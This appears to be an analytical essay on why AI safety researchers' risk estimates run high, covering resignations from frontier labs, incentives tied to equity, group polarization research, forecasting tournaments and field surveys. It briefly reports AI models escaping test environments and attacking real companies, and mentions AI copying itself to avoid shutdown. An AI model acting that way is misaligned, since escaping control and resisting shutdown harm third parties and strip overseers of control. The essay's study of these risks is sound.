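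Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. Anything that doubles the odds adds one unit, whether it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%. The second improvement saves about 17 times as many expected lives, so the scale mainly helps people see their work as worthwhile when they think they will probably fail. He said explicitly that dying with dignity did not mean giving up, and he warned readers against desperate or unethical schemes.

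MIRI's leaders then changed the organization's work. In January 2024, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, listed its priorities as policy, communications and research, in that order. Its communications strategy that year was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book, and in 2026 MIRI was still campaigning for a halt. Some of its staff do a different kind of technical work, studying how governments could verify compliance with an agreement to halt AI development.

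MIRI's very high estimates remained in the field after this change, because campaigners at a non-profit still count as members. But a survey limited to technical researchers would now miss most of these estimates, so its average would be lower.

### Whether technical safety work does harm

Some worried people go further than MIRI and argue that technical safety research makes things worse. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method Christiano helped develop. It was meant as a step towards alignment, but it also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell, and the success of ChatGPT intensified the race between companies. Christiano replied in 2023 that others would soon have developed the method anyway. He also thought that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt once they noticed.

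Critics also worry that a respected safety team makes a lab look more responsible than it is, and that good results on today's models give managers the confidence to train more dangerous ones. The usual reply is that if worried researchers refuse these jobs, less worried people will take them. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, reported in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many safety researchers feel torn between leaving, which could let "less conscientious people" replace them, and staying, which could mean contributing to enormous harm.

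The reply can be made more precise. Let b be the good a researcher does in a lab post, h the harm the post does by speeding up the race, k the share of b that a replacement would achieve, and v the good the researcher could do elsewhere. If the lab is certain to fill the post and the harm would be the same, then

value of staying = b − h

value of leaving = kb − h + v

A replacement would do the same harm, so the harm cancels out, and the researcher should leave if the good they would do elsewhere (v) is greater than the good lost by replacing them, (1 − k)b. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the researcher does 10 units of good (b) and 12 of harm (h), and a replacement would do 70% as much good (k = 0.7). The post does more harm than good, yet resigning to do nothing useful would make matters worse by 3 units. If the lab left the post empty, the same resignation would improve matters by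 2 units.

The reply is therefore a poor argument for staying if the replacement would be nearly as good. With k at 0.95, the researcher needs to do only half a unit of good elsewhere to justify leaving. Labs also don't always replace the people they lose. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. When its two leaders left in May 2024, the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

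### Resignations from frontier labs

One of those two leaders, Jan Leike, left mainly because of how OpenAI was managed. He wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Leike was among the field's more hopeful researchers, and he joined Anthropic later that month to continue the same kind of work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier, was very worried and distrustful. He told the New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. But he had worked at OpenAI for about two years, and he said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

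David Robinson also quit over his employer's conduct. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026, he called his former colleagues smart people who try to make good choices, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reported that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which have layers of backup so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

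A researcher with a p(doom) of 2% could agree with all of Robinson's criticisms. He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes an extract in which he said this approach "guarantees periodic failures". That claim about how the company works could be true even if none of the failures would ever threaten humanity.

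Steven Adler and Jacob Coxon put more weight on the race between companies. Adler said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development when he announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible comes under pressure to speed up when others cut corners.

Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation post, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to develop advanced AI first. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic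 compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competition to force it to cut corners later.

Mrinank Sharma's departure is harder to classify. Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. His resignation letter gave no p(doom) and said that the world was in peril not just from AI but also from bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry.

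Whether researchers leave out of fear or distrust affects the average p(doom) of those who stay. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 50 with a p(doom) of 40% and 50 with one of 10%, for a mean of 25%. Half of each group distrusts the managers. If ten distrustful people leave, five from each group, the mean stays at 25%. If all ten come from the distrustful half of the 40% group, it falls to 23.3%. Even if all 25 people in that half leave, it falls only to 20%. Public resignations cannot show which case is closest to the truth, because nobody has published the estimates of the colleagues who stayed.

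The effect on the whole field also depends on where people go. Leike's move changed the average level of worry at OpenAI and Anthropic but not across the field. The same is true of the move by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who went to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and said he was not leaving for lack of support. Benton also stayed in the field when he left to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems.

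Coxon's case is different because he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and not on safety, so his resignation did not take anyone out of the safety field. He then left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), and began to call publicly for a slowdown. If he makes a career of that, he will join the safety field and probably raise its average level of concern about risk.

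### The price of leaving and of speaking

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a certain time, and employees who leave before then lose the unvested shares. At Anthropic, no shares vest in the first six months. Coxon resigned after four months and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company went against his financial interest.

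OpenAI also used to require departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, or some 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported these terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them, released most former employees from the agreement and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included similar promises not to criticize the company, and said it would not enforce them.

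Suppose an employee owns $1 million of vested shares and is waiting for another $1 million to vest. The expected financial losses from leaving or speaking are:

| Choice | Ordinary terms | OpenAI's terms before May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave quietly | $1 million | $1 million |
| Leave and criticize the company | $1 million | $2 million |
| Stay and criticize it, with a 10% chance of dismissal | $100,000 | $100,000 |

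(The last row assumes that a dismissed employee then signs the agreement and keeps the vested shares.)

Researchers with large holdings of unvested shares therefore have more reason to speak up than to resign, as long as they are unlikely to be dismissed. But Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the facts of that case, colleagues who hear of it may decide that speaking up is riskier than they had thought.

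The financial cost of resigning also affects who leaves. If it is $1 million, mildly worried people will mostly stay, and those who leave will tend to be very worried, already rich, or too new to have much to lose. Their views would therefore be a bad guide to what the typical critic inside the company thinks. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which should make it easier for long-serving staff to sell theirs and leave.

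### Protest from inside

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements to stay silent about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, to allow open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they thought speaking openly would put them at risk.

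Two years later, in July 2026, far more employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. It had more than 1,300 signatories from across the frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Part of the increase probably reflects greater worry, after a year in which AI models had broken out of test environments and attacked real companies. But the second letter was also presumably much safer to sign, because the first criticized the signatories' employers, while the second asked for something that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI would endorse within a few months.

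Individual staff have also become blunter. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was right and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

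Marks was describing an impression rather than survey results, but if it is right, the most worried people have not all left Anthropic. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more about the models, or because they joined when most recruits came from the AI safety community. They may also have more shares to lose by leaving.

Coxon's exit seems to have encouraged voice among those who stayed, which doesn't fit the simplest version of Hirschman's theory. Coxon's post also prompted Benton, who had planned to explain his own departure at some point, to write about it that week. Hirschman later revised his view. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he described how exit and voice had strengthened each other in 1989, when people fleeing the country set off protests by those who remained.

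The threat of further exits may also give the remaining critics some influence. Coxon said at Stanford in November 2026 that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). Coxon meant this as an accusation, but if executives worry enough about losing staff to change what they say, a believable threat to leave might also affect their decisions.

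*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the most detailed account of worry inside the labs. More than two dozen sources described a debate over whether the companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

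The article's two dozen sources are a small share of the thousands of people the two companies employ, and frightened employees have more reason than calm ones to talk to a reporter. Even so, the article makes it hard to believe that resignations have left only complacent staff at the labs. The models' behaviour may have raised the average risk estimate among the remaining staff by more than the departures of worried colleagues lowered it.

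OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Staff pressure may have contributed to these decisions, but so may the incidents, the prospect of regulation or the companies' own plans.

### Bengio's call and the case for staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to resign. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He admitted that he had played down warnings about AI for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he asked readers to think honestly about whether they wanted to take part in work that might be bringing humanity closer to disaster.

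Bengio mainly argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use such AI morally. He thinks none of the companies and neither country is ready to build it safely. He offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, as an alternative place to work. It is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio says LawZero and similar groups are short of staff, which gives him an interest in persuading people to leave the companies, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

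He grants that lab employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Researchers who study deception in AI models need access to the models most capable of it, and the strongest models are not public. Insiders can also object before a model is trained or released, while outsiders may learn of a danger only after an accident. Even Garriga-Alonso, who had quit his safety job, wanted Anthropic's alignment staff to stay.

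Benton's choice weakens the argument from access a little. METR evaluates the companies' systems from outside, and he hopes to change their incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. But outside evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them, unless the law requires more. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

Worried researchers who stay at a lab do little good if they stop objecting. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an atmosphere in which people accept that the race is happening and make their own work as safe as they can, even if they think everything may spiral out of control. In this case despair leads worried researchers to stay rather than leave, and a lab full of them would have a high average p(doom) but very little protest.

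Hirschman noticed a similar trap among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. When an organization produces a public evil, meaning a harm that nobody can escape by leaving, its members have a reason to stay and limit the damage. That reason seems stronger as the organization gets worse, so they may find it harder to leave just when leaving would have the most effect. An AI catastrophe would be a public evil because it would kill former employees along with everyone else. A researcher who stays to prevent the worst could guard against the trap by writing down in advance what would make them resign, such as the release of a model that had failed its safety tests.

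## Peer influence versus selection as causes of similar beliefs

Colleagues in AI safety may hold similar views because they were alike when they joined, or because they have talked to one another every day since. Talking can bring their views closer together with or without changing the average. Suppose three colleagues have p(doom)s of 20%, 30% and 40%. If discussion brings them all to 30%, they agree more but their mean stays the same. If it brings them to 35%, 40% and 45%, they also agree more, but their mean rises by 10 points. Only the second kind of change could help explain why the field's average is high.

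### Experiments on group polarization

*Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes experiments in which discussion tended to move a group further in the direction its median member already leaned. The first experiments on group polarization, in the 1960s, had seemed to show that discussion simply made people more willing to take risks, but Taiwanese participants became more cautious after discussing many of the questions that had made Americans bolder.

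In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes. Participants first worked alone, rating statements about Charles de Gaulle from −3 to +3. Small groups then discussed each statement until they agreed on a rating. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, reports that the average rating of de Gaulle rose from +0.90 to +1.18. In a second experiment, about Americans, a mildly unfavourable average of −0.61 fell to −1.09. The shift remained when participants gave their own ratings again after the discussion.

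A group's average can become more extreme even if no member does. Suppose four people give ratings of +5, +2, +1 and −2, which average 1.5. If discussion moves only the dissenter, from −2 to 0, the average rises to 2. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the reported polarization came from minorities moving toward the majority in this way. In a safety team, a lone sceptic who did so would raise the average p(doom) much as a sceptic who resigned would. But a 1971 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop found that individuals' own positions also became more extreme, at least on subjects where most people already leaned the same way.

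An earlier experiment by Myers and Bishop allows a rough comparison between sorting and influence. They put people with more and less racial prejudice into separate groups and asked them about race relations, on a scale from −9 to +9. Discussion moved the more prejudiced groups from −1.10 to −3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them was 4.0 points before discussion and 6.4 points afterwards, so sorting produced about 63% of the final gap and discussion produced the rest.

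In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups drawn from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, and views within the groups became more alike. One more discussion changed these people's views even though many of them had presumably lived among like-minded neighbours for years.

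Polarization could push a group's p(doom) up or down. Researchers usually measure how extreme a view is by its distance from the middle of the scale. On a probability scale the middle is 50%, so a team that averages 20% leans towards expecting no catastrophe, and discussion might lower its estimate. But if the team's members compare themselves with outsiders at 5%, they lean towards worry, and discussion might raise their estimate. Experiments on attitudes to de Gaulle can't show which comparison people make about AI.

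### Arguments and approval

One standard explanation of polarization is that people hear a one-sided set of arguments. Each member of a group knows some of the reasons for the view the group favors and learns others through discussion. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 experiment, 76% of the arguments favored the side that most participants already preferred. A researcher who worries about deceptive models may learn from colleagues to worry about engineered diseases and races between companies as well, and hear few reasons to worry less. The filter that Trammell described makes this imbalance worse, because many people who could have given those reasons stopped listening long ago.

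The other standard explanation, social comparison, is that people want to see themselves, and be seen, in a certain way. Someone who takes pride in being more alert to AI risk than most people may have a p(doom) of 10%. If they join a team where 10% sounds complacent, they have to raise their estimate to still count as unusually alert.

Social pressure can change what people say. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants had to pick the line that matched another in length, after actors posing as participants had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Over twelve questions, about 70% of participants went along with the actors at least once. In a later experiment, 19% of people asked alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who learned that four others all agreed.

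If good arguments raised a safety researcher's estimate of the risk from 10% to 30%, the researcher should remember them and stay near 30% after changing jobs. A researcher who raised the estimate to gain colleagues' approval might drift back among less worried colleagues, or give a lower number in an anonymous survey. Arguments can't fully explain polarization, since it also occurs when people learn one another's conclusions but not their reasons.

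### Counting the same evidence twice

Polarization doesn't require anyone to reason badly. In Glaeser and Sunstein's model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the damages a jury should award. Before seeing any evidence, everyone's best guess is 0. Each person then receives a signal S, which is the true value plus a random error. P₀ is the precision of the initial guess, meaning one divided by its variance, and P₁ is the precision of each signal. Someone with only one signal should estimate

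P₁S/(P₀ + P₁)

If I people share their signals, and their errors are independent, they should all estimate

P₁ΣS/(P₀ + I·P₁)

where ΣS is the sum of the signals. Suppose P₀ is 4, P₁ is 1 and three people have signals of 0, 1 and 2. Alone, they estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together they should estimate 3/7, or 0.43, which is higher than any of them thought before. Each had been cautious because one weak signal isn't much to go on, and pooling the signals gives them good reason to be less cautious.

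The calculation changes if they share a source. Let ν be the share of the error variance that is common to everyone, for example because they all read the same misleading report. The right estimate is now

P₁ΣS/((1 + ν(I − 1))P₀ + I·P₁)

With ν at one-half, the three people should estimate 3/11, or 0.27. Glaeser and Sunstein suggest that people are often "Credulous Bayesians", who update on what others tell them but underestimate how much of it comes from the same source. They model this by replacing ν with λν, where λ runs from 1 for someone who corrects fully to 0 for someone who doesn't correct at all. At λ = 0, the three people go back to estimating 0.43, which is less accurate than it could be, and they are too confident in it.

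The same mistake is easy to make with a p(doom). Suppose three colleagues each start at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each reads a report about a deceptive model and doubles those odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Then they meet, and each learns that the other two also doubled their odds. If they read three independent reports, each should double the odds twice more, to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If they all read the same report, they should stay at 10%. A credulous group goes to 30% in both cases because it treats the reports as independent even when they are the same.

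Having more colleagues can make the error worse. Ten credulous people who had all read that one report would end up at 98%. Glaeser and Sunstein show that accuracy can fall as a group grows, if enough of the error is shared and people don't correct for it enough. They also find that adding people who rely on different sources improves accuracy more for credulous groups than for groups that reason perfectly.

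Their main evidence for credulity is that groups polarize even when their members have little to learn from each other. Affirmative action and same-sex unions had been in the news for years, and few participants in Colorado knew enough about climate science to teach the others anything. But finding out that a thoughtful person agrees with you is some evidence that you are right, so part of the shift may have been reasonable. Researchers at a frontier lab can learn more from each other than the Colorado participants could if they run separate experiments, but about as little if they mostly discuss the same few papers.

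Selection can lead to real changes of mind because credulous people treat their acquaintances as a random sample of the population. Suppose an employer hires only people with a p(doom) above 10%. A new recruit at 15% finds that no colleagues are below 10%, mistakes this effect of the hiring policy for evidence about AI, and moves to 25%. A survey that followed the recruit would correctly record a within-person change, but the change wouldn't have happened without the earlier selection.

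### Why similarity doesn't reveal its cause

Parents sometimes ask a child, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list reasons why a boy called Ian might say yes about his friend Joey. Joey's example might inspire him. They might have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges. They might instead have become friends because they both love roller-coasters, and the same taste for thrills leads them both to jump. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying.

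Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him, and someone who just watches them jump can't tell whether he does. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when an unobserved trait affects both whom people associate with and how they behave, observational data can't separate influence from homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties) without strong extra assumptions.

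Following people over time doesn't separate peer influence from selection. Suppose half of a field's researchers give a lot of weight to long theoretical arguments, and new papers raise their risk estimates from 20% to 30% in a year, while everyone else stays at 10%. If people share offices only with others of the same kind, everyone with a worried office-mate becomes more worried and nobody else does. Nobody has influenced their office-mates, but the pattern looks the same as if they had. Comparing only people who gave the same estimate last year doesn't solve this either, because they can still differ in other ways, such as how they respond to theoretical arguments.

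Data on who follows whom can't reliably show influence either. If a famous researcher influences junior ones, the famous researcher's p(doom) should predict theirs a year later better than theirs predict the famous researcher's. But Shalizi and Thomas produced this kind of asymmetry in a simulation with no influence. It can arise when the people whom others look up to differ from their followers in some hidden way.

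Their simulations also produced the reverse illusion, in which influence looks like the effect of a personal trait. If mathematicians in AI safety mostly talked to other mathematicians, and one of them persuaded the rest to worry, mathematical training would predict a high p(doom) in a survey even if it had no effect on anyone's judgement.

Shared surroundings can also make people's beliefs similar. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) points out that people with ties to one another are often exposed to the same events. Everyone on a lab's safety team may raise their estimate of the risk in the week a model escapes from a test environment, and they might have done so even without speaking to each other. Researchers could in principle measure all the relevant traits and events, but such detailed data is expensive to collect, and they can rarely be sure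 it is complete.

Influence is easier to detect when people don't choose their colleagues. American appeals courts generally assign judges to three-member panels at random. Glaeser and Sunstein report that Republican appointees vote especially conservatively, and Democratic appointees especially liberally, when they sit only with appointees of their own party. The pattern holds in more than twenty areas of law, and selection of colleagues can't easily explain it. However, a judge may vote with two colleagues without being persuaded, so the votes may not reflect private beliefs.

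### Four months of persuasion

The forum argument about Tetlock's forecasters concerned the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Waiting until 2100 to pay the winners was impractical, so for distant questions the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts.

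The AI experts ended with a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, against the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger and colleagues found that neither group had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. They thought this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if participants sought support for their existing beliefs. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried other participants were about the distant future. Having worried colleagues could cause that mistake, but so could the common habit of assuming that others think as we do.

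The discussion may have been too thin to persuade many people. One participant complained that it was spread over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements, and others said many answers were low-effort. A weak attempt at persuasion could fail even if people's beliefs were fairly easy to change.

By 2025, enough short-range questions had answers to compare the two groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions and finds almost no difference overall. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance.

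Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it happened, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. But on some climate technologies, the forecasters who expected faster progress were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

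People who answered the short-term questions more accurately were no more or less worried about long-term risk. These results therefore can't show which group's view of extinction risk was more accurate, or whether either group had adopted its view from like-minded colleagues.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive discussion in its adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk. The 11 participants on each side spent eight weeks working together to find out why they disagreed, by reading, writing forecasts and talking online and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the wider effective altruism community.

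The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 report on the project gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Before | After | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |

The gap between the groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds, and even that may overstate how much they persuaded each other. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Some movement towards the middle is also likely when organisers pick people for their strong views, because a few will have given unusually extreme answers the first time.

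Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement. Both also thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

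The researchers traced much of the disagreement to more general views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

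Evidence due by 2030 seemed unlikely to close the gap. One of the most useful questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Participants expected to be influenced by people they trusted. Both groups would find it especially informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something new, rather than follow them to fit in. This would be sensible if the peers had different sources of information, but if they had all reacted to the same event, participants would be counting the same evidence more than once.

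Both projects suggest that argument between people with different views does little to erase the differences. This fits the idea that people enter AI safety, or stay out of it, because of attitudes they already have towards theory and sudden change. But researchers could also pick up a taste for long theoretical arguments from colleagues and then find it hard to lose. Beliefs formed over ten years of friendly conversation might survive eight weeks of argument as well as beliefs people held before they entered the field.

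The projects also mixed people who disagreed, whereas polarization is strongest in groups that already lean the same way. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the collaboration, less than an ordinary work week. A safety researcher may spend that long among like-minded colleagues every week for years, and neither project measured the effect of such prolonged exposure.

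## What surveys of the field show since 2022

Many people moved into AI safety from universities and AI companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Machine learning researchers usually have lower p(doom)s than safety researchers, so the newcomers may have lowered the field's average or widened its range of views. If only the most worried academics and engineers came, they may have changed neither. It is hard to tell which happened by comparing surveys from before and after 2022, because the respondents and the wording of the questions differed.

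### A larger field and two famous recruits

Partial counts give an idea of the field's growth. Bensinger's 2021 survey of the main organizations went to about 117 people, and the MATS fellowship alone offered places to about 120 for summer 2026.

Any employee of a frontier AI company could sign the July 2026 letter about slowing automated AI development, whatever their p(doom), so the signatures don't measure the safety field's beliefs about risk. akrolsmir (2026) copied the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter came out, when there were already 1,134, including 267 anonymous ones.

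Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known recruits from academic machine learning. Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Bengio changed his mind before he changed his work, but a survey of the safety field would count him only as a new member.

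Recruits like these can make experts look more worried while lowering the field's average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean answer among machine learning authors in 2023 was 16.2%, far above their median of 5% because a minority gave very high answers. The means in Bensinger's survey were about 30% and 40%. If someone with a p(doom) of 20% moves from machine learning to AI safety, the average falls in both groups, because 20% is above the machine learning mean and below the AI safety means.

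Lists of famous people's estimates are a poor guide to trends. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10–20% for Hinton and 46% for Paul Christiano, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published about a month later, gives 50% for each. The figures differ because each man has given several estimates in answer to different questions, not because either became more worried.

### Estimates from safety researchers, 2017 to 2026

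In 2017 the career advisers at 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger predicted that year that at least 80% of safety researchers would put a similar risk above 10%, drawing on private correspondence with some of them. Another forum user later doubted this prediction and suggested a bet, which led to the 2021 survey.

| Date | People asked | Event | Replies | Median | Mean |
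|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None (Bensinger's guess) | Future loses much of its value because technical safety research fails | None | Above 10% | None |
| 2020 | Researchers on long-term AI risk | AI catastrophe, including through deliberate misuse | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Staff of the main organizations | Future loses much of its value because of too little technical safety research | 44 (38%) | 20% | 30% |
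| May 2021 | The same people | Same loss, because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend | 44 (38%) | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | Leaders attending a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | 25% | 34% |

The 2026 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half was between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people (15%) gave 70% or more, which is why the mean is so far above the median.

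These answers rule out the simplest version of the threshold model. That version needs a sharp joining threshold at about 14% to turn a population median of 5% into a median of 25%, but about a quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less. A more gradual threshold would fit better.

No respondent gave a p(doom) below 5%. If a tenth of the field's leaders had estimates that low, a random sample of 59 would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of including none of them. Either very few leaders have such low estimates, or the survey's method of finding respondents excluded them.

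### Who answered in February 2026

The published answers come only from leaders whom the Centre for Effective Altruism invited to its summit, who attended, and who agreed to make their answers public. The organisers acknowledged that requiring consent added a bias beyond that from the choice of attendees.

The direction of that last bias is unclear. Employees of a frontier lab might not want a p(doom) of 60% in a public dataset, even without their names, and someone with a p(doom) of 2% might not want to look complacent among worried colleagues. Suppose 80 people had answered and 21 had withheld consent (an invented number). The true median would be between 25% and 50% if all 21 had estimates above 50%, and between 14% and 25% if all had estimates below 14%.

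The dispute over invitations concerned which camps the summit represented. One critic added two camps to MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning: people who study politics and interactions among many AI systems, and a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing ahead. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The critic proposed a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited each camp's strongest opponents of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. The critic also doubted that such a large gathering could consist only of leaders.

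Some attendees had read the summit's agenda and memos before answering. Several popular memos argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or government uses AI to seize permanent power. In the survey, 73% of respondents wanted more resources for this problem, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before they saw the memos, and that attendees' own votes had decided which memos were prominent.

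Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as permanent disempowerment, so two people could expect the same future and give very different estimates of p(doom). One wouldn't count a future in which humans had deliberately handed control to a successor species that shared many of their values. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now, and expected most of the risk to come from things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

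### Machine learning researchers

AI researchers were worried about the risks of AI long before the safety field existed. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

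The research group AI Impacts runs the longest modern series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues much the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Of about 4,271 people contacted in 2022, 738 replied (17%), as did 2,778 of about 20,000 in 2023 (15%). The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5% every time, except on a version of the question about failing to control AI, where it was 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

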